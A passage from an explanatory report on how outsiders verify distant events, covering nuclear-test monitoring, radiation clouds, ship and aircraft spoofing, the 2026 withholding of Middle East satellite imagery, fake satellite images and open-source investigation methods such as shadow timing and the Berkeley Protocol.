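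The stations send more than 30 gigabytes of data a day to Vienna, and it is then forwarded to member states, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. States that have signed the treaty can receive the raw data. Researchers can apply for selected data, and tsunami warning centres receive some in near real time. The public mostly gets statements and summaries.

Member states, including those most likely to be accused of testing, fund the organisation's budget of about $130 million a year. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an August analysis from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), reports that the US had not yet paid its 2026 contribution. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems threaten the monitoring. A few unpaid contributions could therefore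 weaken all four technologies at once.

### Seismometers that anyone can read

Universities and geological surveys run thousands of other seismometers, and many publish their data within minutes. The Global Seismographic Network, which American institutions run with partners abroad, has about 150 stations whose recordings anyone can download. Raspberry Shake, a company in Panama, sells small seismometers to amateurs for a few hundred dollars, and well over a thousand owners share their recordings online.

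An amateur seismometer in a house also records traffic and the washing machine, so it can't match a station in a quiet borehole, but it can still detect an ammunition depot exploding 30 km away. It is useful because the government doesn't own it. A government could order its own seismological institute to say nothing, but it would also have to find the amateurs and persuade neighbouring countries to stay silent. Open recordings also let seismologists anywhere repeat the calculation.

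The official network is better at detecting faint signals and protecting its data from tampering, but open networks make it easier for outsiders to check the result. A society that wants to verify distant explosions needs both, because they have different owners and weaknesses.

### How Sweden noticed Chernobyl

On the morning of 28 April 1986, radioactive dust on a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear power plant in Sweden. The staff suspected a leak in their own reactor and evacuated most of the site, but they found none, and the ground outside was contaminated too. Other stations in Sweden and Finland were also detecting the contamination.

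The dust contained two forms of caesium, and about half as much radioactivity came from caesium-134 as from caesium-137. A nuclear bomb makes almost no caesium-134, which builds up over months inside a working reactor. The dust therefore came from a reactor, and weather records showed that the wind had blown from the Soviet Union.

Swedish diplomats asked officials in Moscow, who said they knew of no accident. At nine that evening, Soviet television read out a short announcement about Chernobyl, roughly 1,240 km from Forsmark. The reactor had exploded almost 68 hours earlier. Because of Sweden's radiation measurements, Soviet officials could no longer hide the accident by staying silent, though the measurements didn't show how many people had died or what the operators had done wrong.

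### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In the autumn of 2017, stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, in the air, although no country had reported an accident. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017* (Masson et al., 2019) compiles more than 1,300 measurements from about 30 countries. The highest reading, in Romania, was 176 millibecquerels per cubic metre, or about one radioactive decay every six seconds in each cubic metre of air. That level was harmless, but thousands of times above what such stations normally measure.

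The measurements supported a chain of inferences:

1. The cloud contained almost nothing else that was radioactive and man-made. A reactor accident or a bomb would also have released caesium and iodine, so the ruthenium probably came from a plant that separates the components of used reactor fuel.
2. Some samples also held a trace of ruthenium-103, at 0.00027 of the activity of ruthenium-106. In fuel fresh from a reactor the ratio is around 2. Ruthenium-103 decays faster, which halves the ratio about every 44 days. Falling from 2 to 0.00027 takes almost 13 halvings, so the fuel had left its reactor about a year and a half earlier. Plants usually wait longer before they process fuel.
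3. The order in which stations detected the cloud, combined with wind records, pointed to the southern Urals. The Mayak plant there processes used fuel. The researchers estimated a release of about 250 terabecquerels, most likely within a single day in late September.

Rosatom, the Russian state company that owns Mayak, denied any accident and suggested that a satellite had burned up in the atmosphere. The International Atomic Energy Agency found no record of a satellite that matched this explanation. Russia's own weather service had reported very high ruthenium levels near Mayak.

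Masson and colleagues had no access to the plant and could not prove which building released the ruthenium. Their case is strong because laboratories under some thirty governments took their own air samples, and a faulty filter in Prague would not have caused a false reading in Bucharest.

### What the network recorded near Lop Nur in June 2020

Disputes about small events are much harder to settle. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. In a statement the same day, CTBTO (2026) replied that its network had detected no event on 22 June 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear test. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reports that a Chinese ambassador cited the statement in rejecting the accusation.

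On 17 February another US official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the evidence. A station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reports that Yeaw called it "a singular explosion". The same day, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed in a second statement that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC.

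The two statements are compatible because the network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far smaller. CTBTO said that its data alone could not establish their cause with confidence, so the data neither confirmed the accusation against China nor ruled it out.

The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for China's ten documented tests between 1990 and 1996. Even the smallest produced waves about 140 times as large as those from the 2020 event. The formula used above for North Korea gives a yield of about 5 tons for the 2020 event, although it was not meant for explosions that small. SWP reports an American estimate of 10 tons.

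A test could have been larger than it looked if China set off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the seismic waves. This method is called decoupling. SWP assumes that it reduces the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, so an apparent yield of 10 tons would mean an actual yield of 200 to 400 tons. It argues that so large a yield points strongly to a nuclear explosion, and that the second signal could be the cavity collapsing. But this estimate assumes that China muffled an explosion, which is part of what the evidence is supposed to show. Without that assumption, a few tons of chemical explosive could have produced the signal, as the analyst Christopher Wright says in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026).

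The CTBTO's coordinates don't fit the collapse theory well either. A collapse would happen where the bomb went off, but the two positions are about 59 km apart, and both are roughly 90 km or more from the sites of China's last tests. Positions calculated from such faint signals can be wrong by tens of kilometres, so a collapse remains possible, but neither event can be tied to a particular tunnel from these coordinates.

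Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, told NPR that the balance between the types of seismic wave was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he thought an earthquake was still possible. SWP says national monitoring stations also recorded the event. Their data would strengthen the case if outsiders could examine it.

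Kitov searched the network's data again with a more sensitive method. Events close to each other produce similar waves, so the method looks for faint signals that resemble those of 76 known events. For 21 to 23 June 2020 it found 30 events in a region slightly larger than France, and the network's routine bulletin had listed only one of them. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00 UTC, which suggests mining and other daytime work. The disputed signals also fall in those hours, though Kitov does not single them out. No analyst had reviewed the 30 detections. The result mainly shows that small shocks are common in the region, so one more is weak evidence of a bomb.

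Other open sources didn't settle the matter. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez found no significant change in one tunnel area between two images, and no event at the site in public earthquake catalogues. The catalogues did include a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 km away, almost certainly the same one that the network's bulletin lists at magnitude 3.87. For an explosion, that difference alone would double the estimated yield.

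Better evidence probably exists. China runs a dense network of seismometers that is largely closed to foreigners, and the geophysicist Paul Richards told Science that its data could settle the question. American aircraft may have sampled the air for radioactive gas. The treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspected site, but only after it enters into force, and nine countries must still ratify it before that happens. In September 2026 the United States set off a chemical explosion underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. Such experiments may help with future disputes, but they can't add data from a second station to the 2020 records.

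### Ships and aircraft that report their own positions

A seismometer records an event whether or not anyone wants it recorded. Public maps of ships and aircraft, by contrast, rely mostly on data that the ships and aircraft broadcast about themselves. Large ships transmit their identity, position and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System, and most airliners use a similar system called ADS-B. Neither system digitally signs its messages, so a receiver can't distinguish a true position from an invented one.

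In June 2021, ship-tracking websites showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching Russia's naval base at Sevastopol, but live webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa, about 300 km away. Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst, found similar false tracks for nearly 100 warships. Someone had evidently fed invented messages into the tracking system, and a reader who trusted the map would have wrongly believed that the two ships had provoked Russia.

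An honest crew can also broadcast a false position. Ships and aircraft usually determine their position from satellite navigation signals, which a stronger transmitter on the ground can imitate. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight operators, estimated that this imitation, called spoofing, affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by August. In June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, the maritime data company Windward counted nearly 1,000 ships a day with disrupted positions in and around the Persian Gulf.

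If four or more receivers record exactly when an aircraft's broadcast arrives, the differences between the times fix its position, whatever the message contains. Seismologists locate earthquakes from wave arrivals in much the same way. Flight-tracking networks use this method where they have enough receivers. It can't locate a ship or aircraft that has switched its transmitter off, although radar satellites can still find many ships.

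### Citizens with Geiger counters

After the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, many people in Japan distrusted the official radiation figures or couldn't find any for their own street. Volunteers founded Safecast, which designs portable Geiger counters and publishes their readings for anyone to use. A typical device records the radiation level and its location every five seconds while a volunteer drives or walks. The collection now holds well over 100 million measurements.

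Safecast's devices share the same type of detector tube, so their readings are comparable. Safecast converts 334 counts a minute to a radiation dose of one microsievert an hour. This conversion is correct for caesium-137, the main long-term contaminant around Fukushima, but less accurate for other substances. Volunteers review each upload before it joins the public map, and repeated drives along the same road expose faulty devices. Hultquist and Cervone compared the map with official surveys in 2018 and found the two agreed closely.

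Short radiation measurements are noisy because radioactive decay is random. At a normal background of 35 counts a minute, a one-minute reading has a typical random error of about 6 counts (the square root of 35), or 17%. Over an hour the count reaches 2,100, and the error falls to about 2%.

A Geiger counter can't identify the substance it detects. It would have missed the ruthenium cloud, because even in Romania the cloud added far less radioactivity to the air than natural radon does. Citizens can check whether their own town is contaminated, but tracing a faint cloud to a factory 2,000 km away still takes laboratories with large air filters. Someone could upload invented readings under many names, so measurements from volunteers who have met are more trustworthy than those from many anonymous accounts.

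### Events that leave no signal, and the people who read the signals

Instruments register energy and matter, so they are poor at showing who caused an event. On 26 September 2022, seismometers in Scandinavia recorded the explosions that destroyed the Nord Stream gas pipelines in the Baltic Sea. Within about a day, seismologists had published the times and locations and said the events were not earthquakes. The first arrest came almost three years later and depended on ordinary detective work.

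Many important events, such as the arrest of an opposition leader, a forged court ruling or an order to shoot, produce no signal that a distant instrument could detect. A state that knows the detection thresholds can also try to stay below them, as the United States says China did.

Few people can read a seismogram, and fewer can judge a magnitude 2.75 event recorded 720 km away. In the Lop Nur dispute, journalists in several countries relied on the same handful of specialists. An adversary could pressure those people more easily than it could alter the seismic waves. Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has published work on detecting North Korean nuclear tests, had been detained in China for nearly two years by July 2026 and faced trial on spying charges, according to AsiaOne's *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests* (2026). Nothing public links the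 case to his research on nuclear tests, but other seismologists with family in China may hesitate to contradict its government.

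## Satellite imagery and who can withhold it

Most people can read a photograph from space more easily than a seismogram. If the depot blew up on Monday, a satellite image from Tuesday may show a crater where a warehouse stood on Sunday. The defence ministry can't stop a satellite from passing overhead, but the few companies and governments that own most of the satellites may be able to keep the images from the public. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, several of these owners delayed or withheld images of the Middle East.

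### Resolution, revisit time and cloud

Optical satellites photograph sunlight reflected from the ground, so they need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes. They work at night and through cloud, but their images are grainy and grey and take practice to interpret.

Resolution is roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. If the depot's warehouse measures 60 by 30 metres, it fills 18 pixels at a resolution of 10 metres, 200 pixels at 3 metres and 20,000 pixels at 30 centimetres. The 10-metre image may show that the warehouse has gone, but only the 30-centimetre image would show a hole in its roof or the trucks parked outside.

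Revisit time is the interval between two images of the same place, and it limits how precisely the images can date an event. Daily images can date the explosion to within one day, while images taken every five days leave a five-day gap. Cloud widens the gap. If each pass has a 60% chance of cloud, two passes in ten days give a 1 − 0.6² = 64% chance of at least one clear image, while ten passes give 1 − 0.6¹⁰ = 99.4%. The real difference is smaller because cloudy days tend to cluster.

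| Satellites | Type | Approximate resolution | Approximate revisit time | Who controls release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-1 | Radar | 20 m | 6 to 12 days | European Union |
| Sentinel-2 | Optical | 10 m | 5 days | European Union |
| Planet's Doves | Optical | 3 to 4 m | 1 day | Planet Labs, United States |
| Vantor's WorldView | Optical | 30 cm | On request | Vantor, United States |
| Airbus's Pléiades Neo | Optical | 30 cm | On request | Airbus, France |

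The Sentinel satellites belong to Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, which normally publishes their images free of charge within hours. The sharpest images come from companies, which point their satellites where customers ask.

Even a perfect image shows only what is visible from above, so it can't show who fired a missile or how many people were in a building, and the scene may be a deception. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* mentions that Russia has painted exact silhouettes of its bombers onto runways. Radar could expose these paintings because flat paint doesn't return the echoes of a metal aircraft, but a full-size metal decoy might fool both optical and radar satellites.

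### How radar comparison finds destroyed buildings

An upright building usually gives a strong radar echo because microwaves bounce off the ground and then off its wall, back towards the satellite. Rubble scatters the waves in many directions. A computer can therefore search a whole country for places where the echo changed.

In April 2026 Bellingcat, a group that investigates events using publicly available images and records, released the Iran Conflict Damage Proxy Map. Bellingcat's *When Satellite Imagery Goes Dark* explains that the map runs a statistical test on Sentinel-1 radar images. It updates a tool that Ollie Ballinger, a lecturer at University College London, wrote for Gaza in 2023 to estimate how many buildings in an area were damaged. A test of this kind works as follows:

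1. For each pixel, the software takes the echoes from many passes before the war and calculates their average and their spread.
2. It does the same for the passes after a chosen date.
3. It divides the change in the average by the change that ordinary variation would produce:

t = |average after − average before| / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations before and after, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of passes.

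4. It marks the pixels where t is large and compares them with a map of building outlines.

Suppose 20 passes before the war gave an average echo of −6 decibels with a standard deviation of 1, and 4 passes afterwards gave −9 with a standard deviation of 1.2. Then t = 3 / √(0.05 + 0.36), or about 4.7, which chance would rarely produce. A change of 0.3 decibels would give a t of about 0.5, which could easily be ordinary variation.

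The map is only a proxy for damage, because the test detects changed echoes, which construction or flooding can also cause. A large city may also cover a million pixels, so a threshold that falsely marks one undamaged pixel in a thousand would produce about a thousand false alarms. A cluster of marked pixels shows investigators where to look, but they need a sharper image to see what stood there and what hit it.

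Another method uses the echo's phase, the point in the wave's cycle at which it returns. An undamaged building returns nearly the same pattern of phases on every pass from the same angle. Researchers call the similarity between two passes coherence and measure it on a scale from 0 to 1. Sentinel-1's waves are only 5.6 centimetres long, so even small movements of the reflecting surfaces lower the coherence, and a collapse usually lowers it a lot.

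The Washington Post reported on a study in which Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek of the research lab Conflict Ecology used this method. They compared radar data from before the war with data from 2 to 10 March and found damage in widely separated parts of Iran. The analysis can't detect damage in farmland or other vegetated areas, because leaves and crops move between satellite passes, which makes coherence low even without damage. Conflict Ecology's *Building Damage Assessment Portal* (2026) reports that by 17 April the lab had assessed all of Iran and Lebanon up to their ceasefires.

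Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on Sentinel-1. An error in its data, or an order to withhold that data, would affect both.

### How Planet and Vantor closed their archives

In the first days of the war, newsrooms used commercial satellite images to report damage that governments had not acknowledged, including at American bases in the Gulf and a girls' school in Minab. Many of the images came from Planet Labs, a Californian company whose more than 200 satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day.

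CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) traces how Planet then cut off access. On 6 March the company announced a 96-hour delay on new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes a notice to clients that excluded Iran from the delay, so at this stage the rule mainly protected places where American and allied forces were stationed. Arana's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) reported on 10 March that Planet had lengthened the delay to two weeks. The longer delay also covered all of Iran.

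On 4 April Planet indefinitely stopped releasing images of the region. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that the decision covered images taken since 9 March and that Planet expected it to last until the war ended. Under the two-week rule, customers should already have had images up to about 21 March, so the company apparently withdrew nearly two weeks of images it had already released. Planet promised exceptions for urgent needs or "in the public interest", but it would judge each case itself.

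Planet told customers in its email that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold images voluntarily. Vantor, the other large American supplier, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. Vantor said it was applying its own long-standing policy, which lets it limit who can order new images or buy existing ones of areas where American and allied forces are operating. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the Pentagon has declined to clarify them, so outsiders can't tell how much of Vantor's policy was its own choice.

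### What changed in the summer and autumn

SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that Planet was restoring its Middle East imagery. But access did not return to normal, and the restrictions were back in the news on 11 November, when Ballinger and Toombs's New York Times opinion video, *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (2026), described a blackout lasting "much of this year".

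Some outlets then presented the restrictions as new. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, wrote of "new pressures" on the companies. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) repeated the story at the end of November. Both articles trace back to the same opinion video, so they count as one piece of evidence, and the restrictions they describe had been in force since the spring.

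The other evidence points to a gradual reopening. On 6 October Apollo Mapping, which resells satellite images, told customers in its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the closed zones had "shrunk significantly" in recent weeks. It said the zones had included some places in Europe and North America. Abdel-Ghani's own article carried a Planet image of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September. Militarnyi also says that Planet had partly restored access by the time the video appeared, but doesn't list the areas that remained closed. There was therefore no clear second shutdown by the American companies in the autumn, although restrictions had at some point covered Gaza and southern Lebanon as well as American bases. The main development that autumn concerned Europe.

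### The undeclared European delays

When Planet closed its archive, many investigators turned to the Sentinels. They didn't know that some of those images were arriving late too.

The EU had done this before. In the spring of 2025, while the United States was bombing Houthi forces in Yemen, users of Copernicus noticed gaps in its imagery of the Red Sea. Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* cites an expert who thought the EU might be trying to protect ships. The United States had recently accused a Chinese company of supplying images that helped the Houthis target American warships.

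The first public decision came in July 2026. According to Malagis, the Council of the EU adopted Decision 2026/1716 on 13 July and published it the next day. It ordered a 24-hour delay on Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data from part of the Gulf of Oman. InternetUA's *ЄС відклав оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через запит США* (2026), citing SpaceNews, reports that the United States had requested the delay in a diplomatic note of 26 May. Two weeks after publishing the decision, the EU declared it null and void and removed it from the record.

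The delay stayed in force anyway. Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, an analysis for Bellingcat published on 29 October, examined when Sentinel images became available and found four regions with delays:

| Region | Delay first seen | Images affected | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Sea | 2025 | Optical | No |
| Gulf of Aden and western Arabian Sea | 2025 | Optical | No |
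| Eastern Mediterranean, all of Gaza, parts of Israel and the West Bank | 28 March 2026 | Optical and radar | No |
| Gulf of Oman | 15 July 2026 | Optical and radar | Yes, then withdrawn |

The delayed part of the Gulf of Oman was also larger than the area covered by the decision. The Mediterranean delay began two months before the American note about the Gulf of Oman, so that note can't explain it. An EU spokesperson told Bellingcat that the Mediterranean delay had nothing to do with events in Gaza and was meant to reduce threats from the wider war, including Iran's attacks on its neighbours. The spokesperson would not comment on whether American ships in the area were the reason.

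In late October, Israeli forces demolished homes in the West Bank city of Hebron. Sentinel-2 photographed the city on 26 October, but the western half of the image did not appear until the next day. Even that one-day delay held up anyone trying to confirm the demolitions.

On 5 November the European Commission admitted to "restrictive measures" on its satellite images, according to AFP's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). It did not confirm which areas were affected or explain the withdrawn decision, and said that such procedures stay secret unless the Council decides otherwise.

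Bellingcat could discover the delay because Copernicus's public catalogue shows when each image was taken and when it appeared. A supplier without such a catalogue could delay or drop images with much less risk of discovery.

### Licences, contracts and requests

The strongest formal power over American satellite companies is the licence each has needed since 1992 from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. CJR explains that these licences allow "shutter control", under which the government can order a company to withhold images for national security. Because the order goes to a satellite operator rather than a newspaper, it largely avoids the constitutional protection of the press.

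The government has never formally used shutter control. A 2020 rule change made it harder to use, by requiring that restrictions apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". Those limits don't apply to informal requests. Planet described its April withholding as voluntary, so its customers had no formal order to challenge.

Satellite companies have a financial reason to agree to withhold imagery. Ballinger points out that the American government is their biggest customer. Planet's defence and intelligence business, the fastest-growing part of the company, expanded by more than 50% in 2025.

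Governments have also restricted satellite images through purchases, laws, and agreements with companies. In October 2001, as the war in Afghanistan began, the Pentagon bought all the available capacity of the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. In 1996, Congress passed the Kyl–Bingaman Amendment, which barred American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign suppliers. Opinio Juris (2025) argues that the resulting blur hid evidence of settlement expansion and home demolitions for years. In 2024, Ukraine signed an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its territory because it feared that Russia would exploit the images.

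The United States may soon tighten its control over satellite imagery. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts.

The number of satellites is a poor measure of how many independent sources a society has. After one email, most customers lost access to images from Planet's 200 satellites, and they would also have lost access to another 200 under the same management. Planet opened a factory in Berlin in September 2026 that could build up to 60 satellites a year, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Opens State-of-the-Art Satellite Manufacturing in Berlin* (2026). These satellites will add little independence if the American parent company controls their images.

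Separate owners don't guarantee independence either. Planet is a private company and Copernicus is a public programme of 27 countries, yet each withheld images after a request from the American government, making it a common cause of failure for both.

Common Space, a non-profit, wants to launch a satellite for journalists and aid workers. Its co-founder, Bill Greer, used to work for the company that is now Vantor. The group would need a country outside American control to license the satellite, safeguards against misuse, and enough money to build and launch it. NASA's long-running Landsat series is one of the main public alternatives, but the Trump administration has withdrawn funding for its next satellite and told NASA to study whether companies could take over the programme.

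### The security case for withholding images

Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to target allied personnel and civilians. This is a serious reason, because anyone who can buy an image could pass it to an army. A fresh image of an airbase shows which aircraft are parked there and whether the last missile hit, so an attacker knows whether to fire again. Iranian attacks were killing people during these weeks, including six American service members at a port in Kuwait.

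But the images become much less useful for targeting as they age. A ship travelling at 15 knots can be almost 670 kilometres away after a day. A hangar stays in place, but withholding new images doesn't hide its location, because an enemy can find the coordinates in images from before the war. New images mainly reveal aircraft, vehicles and damage, and most of that information is out of date within days or weeks.

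Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center in California, told CJR that a two-week delay solves the targeting problem. He doubted that an indefinite hold did more, and guessed that officials were embarrassed by what the images had revealed. Greer also suspected that the aim was to limit what the public could see. Nobody has published evidence of that motive, and the officials who could explain the request have declined to comment. Whatever the motive, protecting American troops is a weak reason for restrictions broad enough to withhold images of Gaza indefinitely.

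Delayed release also hinders verification. The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while official accounts are still in dispute. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, says in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that a two-week delay forces investigators to qualify their findings more carefully until they can see the site.

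Geoawesome accepts the security argument for a delay but stresses that a delay is very different from a blackout. A 24-hour delay makes Copernicus less useful for following fast events, but investigators can still use the images later, and can date an explosion as precisely as they could have on the first day. An indefinite hold prevents both uses for as long as it lasts.

An operator could make delays safer by logging a hash of every image as soon as the satellite sends it down. The hash would reveal nothing to an enemy, but when the image came out two weeks later, anyone could use the hash to check that nobody had edited the image in the meantime.

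Critics also argue that the restrictions hurt the wrong people. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, says that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the same places when American companies stopped. CJR reports that there is no evidence that Iranian forces used images from any American supplier. Several outlets reported that Iran received images from China and targeting data from Russia, and in May the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying Iran.

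Chinese images reduce the benefit of withholding American ones from Iran, though more frequent or sharper American images could still have helped it. Journalists and aid groups bear most of the harm from the withholding. Some newsrooms bought pictures from Airbus, which charges a few hundred dollars per image, or from resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany, but small organisations can't do that every day.

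Chinese companies answer to their own government, which might want to hide activity at Lop Nur. A public that can buy from both American and Chinese suppliers is better off than one that relies on only one of them, because the two governments rarely want to hide the same thing.

Another danger, according to Emily Tripp, the director of the monitoring group Airwars, is that investigators increasingly need an expensive satellite image before powerful people will believe their account of civilian harm. When a supplier withholds the images, a government can cite their absence as a reason for doubt, even though it is almost no evidence of whether the harm occurred.

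### Fake satellite images

Forgers have begun to supply fake satellite images where real ones are unavailable. DW's *Fact check* (2026) reported in March that manipulated and AI-generated satellite images were spreading during the Iran war, including an invented view of the Persian Gulf. Few people know what a real satellite image of a given base should look like, and these images have no faces or hands that could reveal a fake.

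A satellite image has one advantage over a phone video, however. It shows a known place at a stated time, and other satellites have probably photographed the same place. Investigators can therefore test it in several ways:

1. They can look for the original in the supplier's catalogue. If the supplier has no image of that place from that time, the picture is probably fake or misdated.
2. They can compare roads, coastlines and undamaged buildings with older images. An AI generator may draw a convincing airbase with a taxiway in the wrong place.
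3. They can measure the shadows. An object of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan(e) on flat ground, where e is the angle of the sun above the horizon. A 20-metre tank casts a 20-metre shadow when the sun is at 45 degrees and a 35-metre shadow at 30 degrees. All the shadows must fit the same date and hour.
4. They can compare the picture with another supplier's image from about the same date. A forger can edit one file, but not the archives of several suppliers.

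The Washington Post used such a comparison to check satellite images released by Iran, which had an obvious interest in the result. The images showed more than a hundred strikes on sites used by the United States and its partners. Reporters compared them with the latest high-resolution Planet images they could get and with coarser images from Copernicus. They found signs that the Iranian images were genuine, and used them to identify damage to individual buildings and radars.

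In older Planet images, the reporters also found ten damaged or destroyed structures that the Iranian release didn't show. In all, they counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than anyone had publicly acknowledged. Propaganda images can therefore be useful evidence if investigators can check them against a source the propagandist doesn't control. The images may still mislead by omission, because the propagandist chooses which sites to include.

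The method is limited by the images available for comparison. Sentinel-2's pixels are 10 metres wide, so its images can confirm that a large warehouse has gone but can't expose a three-metre crater added by a forger. With Planet's recent images, the Post's team could have measured the damage more precisely and been fully confident that the Iranian images were real. Withholding genuine images also makes forgery easier, because it removes the best material for exposing fakes.

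Real images can also mislead if people get the date wrong. In September 2026, viral posts showed whole neighbourhoods of Gaza in ruins and claimed that Google had updated its images of the area. Godin (2026), in *Viral Google Maps Images Shared Widely This Week Show Gaza Ruins*, noted that the images were not entirely new and obtained more recent ones. Google's maps combine images from different dates, so a map may show two neighbouring streets as they were months apart.

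Many investigators use Google Earth to compare a suspicious picture with the real landscape. In July 2026 Google added a generative AI feature to it. Open-source analysts criticised the feature, as did the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which tracks nuclear weapons partly through satellite images. Generated scenery is particularly risky in a reference tool because someone could take a screenshot, crop out any label and pass it off as a photograph, and viewers who recognised the program might trust it. Investigators can guard against this by checking the supplier's original image, with its catalogue number and date, instead of relying on a screenshot.

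## How investigators check events from public traces

A satellite image may show that the depot's warehouse is gone, and a passer-by's video may also show what hit it. Open-source investigation means establishing facts from publicly available images, data and records, using methods that others can repeat. Columbia Journalism Review's *The future of visual investigations, if we can’t trust our eyes* credits these methods to organisations such as Storyful, Forensic Architecture, Bellingcat and the Syrian Archive. The methods became widely known around 2011, during the Arab Spring and the Syrian civil war, when reporting on the spot became too dangerous. The New York Times, the BBC and other large newsrooms later set up their own teams.

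Anyone with a satellite map can check a good investigation by these teams, because it shows which tree in the video matches which tree on the map.

### The method, step by step

Suppose a video appears that seems to show the depot burning. An investigator would typically do the following:

1. Find the earliest copy. The investigator takes stills from the video and runs them through several image search engines, because each covers different pages. If a copy from last year turns up, the video can't show Monday's explosion. Finding no earlier copy proves much less, since a newly generated fake has none either.
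2. Establish who posted it. An account that has posted from the town for years is more credible than one created that morning. Someone who really filmed the fire can usually supply the original file and the clips from just before and after.
3. Match landmarks to a map, which investigators call geolocation. Two fixed objects that line up in the picture, such as a water tower and a chimney, define a line on the map, and the camera must have stood somewhere along it. A second pair gives another line, and the camera stood where the two cross.
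4. Fix the time. The upload gives the latest possible time, and shadows or weather can narrow it down.
5. Compare the video with unrelated records, such as satellite images, seismometer readings and videos by strangers.
6. Preserve the material, with a hash and a timestamp to expose later changes. In practice this comes as early as possible, because platforms delete things. In 2017 YouTube's automatic moderation removed thousands of videos of the Syrian war, including evidence of possible crimes.
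7. Publish the reasoning, with coordinates, marked-up stills and any remaining doubts.

### Telling the time from a shadow

The shadow formula for satellite images also works for pictures taken on the ground. A vertical post of height h and its shadow of length L give the sun's angle e:

tan e = h / L.

For a 2-metre post with a 3.46-metre shadow, tan e is 0.578, so the sun is 30 degrees high. The sun passes through any given height at most twice a day, once on the way up and once on the way down. The place and date therefore leave at most two possible times, which come from the equation

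sin e = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H.

Here φ is the latitude and δ is the sun's declination, the latitude where it is directly overhead that day. H is the sun's angle from its midday position, which changes by 15 degrees an hour.

For example, Minab, a town in southern Iran, is at 27.1 degrees north, and the sun's declination on 28 February is about −8 degrees. For a picture taken in Minab that day, cos H = (0.5 + 0.063) / 0.882 = 0.639, so H is about 50 degrees, or 3 hours 21 minutes. The sun is highest there at about 11:54, so the photographer took the picture at about 8:33 or 15:15. The shadow's direction shows which, because it points north-west in the morning and north-east in the afternoon.

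A 5% error in the shadow's length shifts these times by about six minutes. Around midday the same error could shift the result by 40 minutes, because the sun's height barely changes then. The sun's direction changes fastest at midday, so the shadow's direction then gives a more accurate time than its length. Free tools such as SunCalc do the calculation.

Investigators can also use shadows to rule out a claimed place. In Oslo the sun gets no higher than about 22 degrees on 28 February, so the picture can't have been taken there on that date. But the sun follows almost the same path in mid-October as in late February, so investigators can't distinguish those dates from shadows alone.

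### The Berkeley Protocol

A match that convinces readers may still be useless in court if nobody can show where the file came from or who has handled it since. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, published the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which sets standards for such evidence.

The protocol defines open-source information as anything that a member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. Its main rules are:

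- Assess the legal and security risks before starting, including the risks to people who appear in the material, and collect no more personal data than the investigation needs.
- For each item, save the web address, the page's source code, a capture of the whole page, the media file with its metadata, and context such as the comments. Record who collected it and when, and calculate a hash.
- Keep the original untouched, work on a copy, and log everyone who handles the material. Lawyers call this log the chain of custody.
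- Examine the source, the technical properties of the file and its content separately.
- Test more than one explanation, and disclose the weak points of the one that survives.

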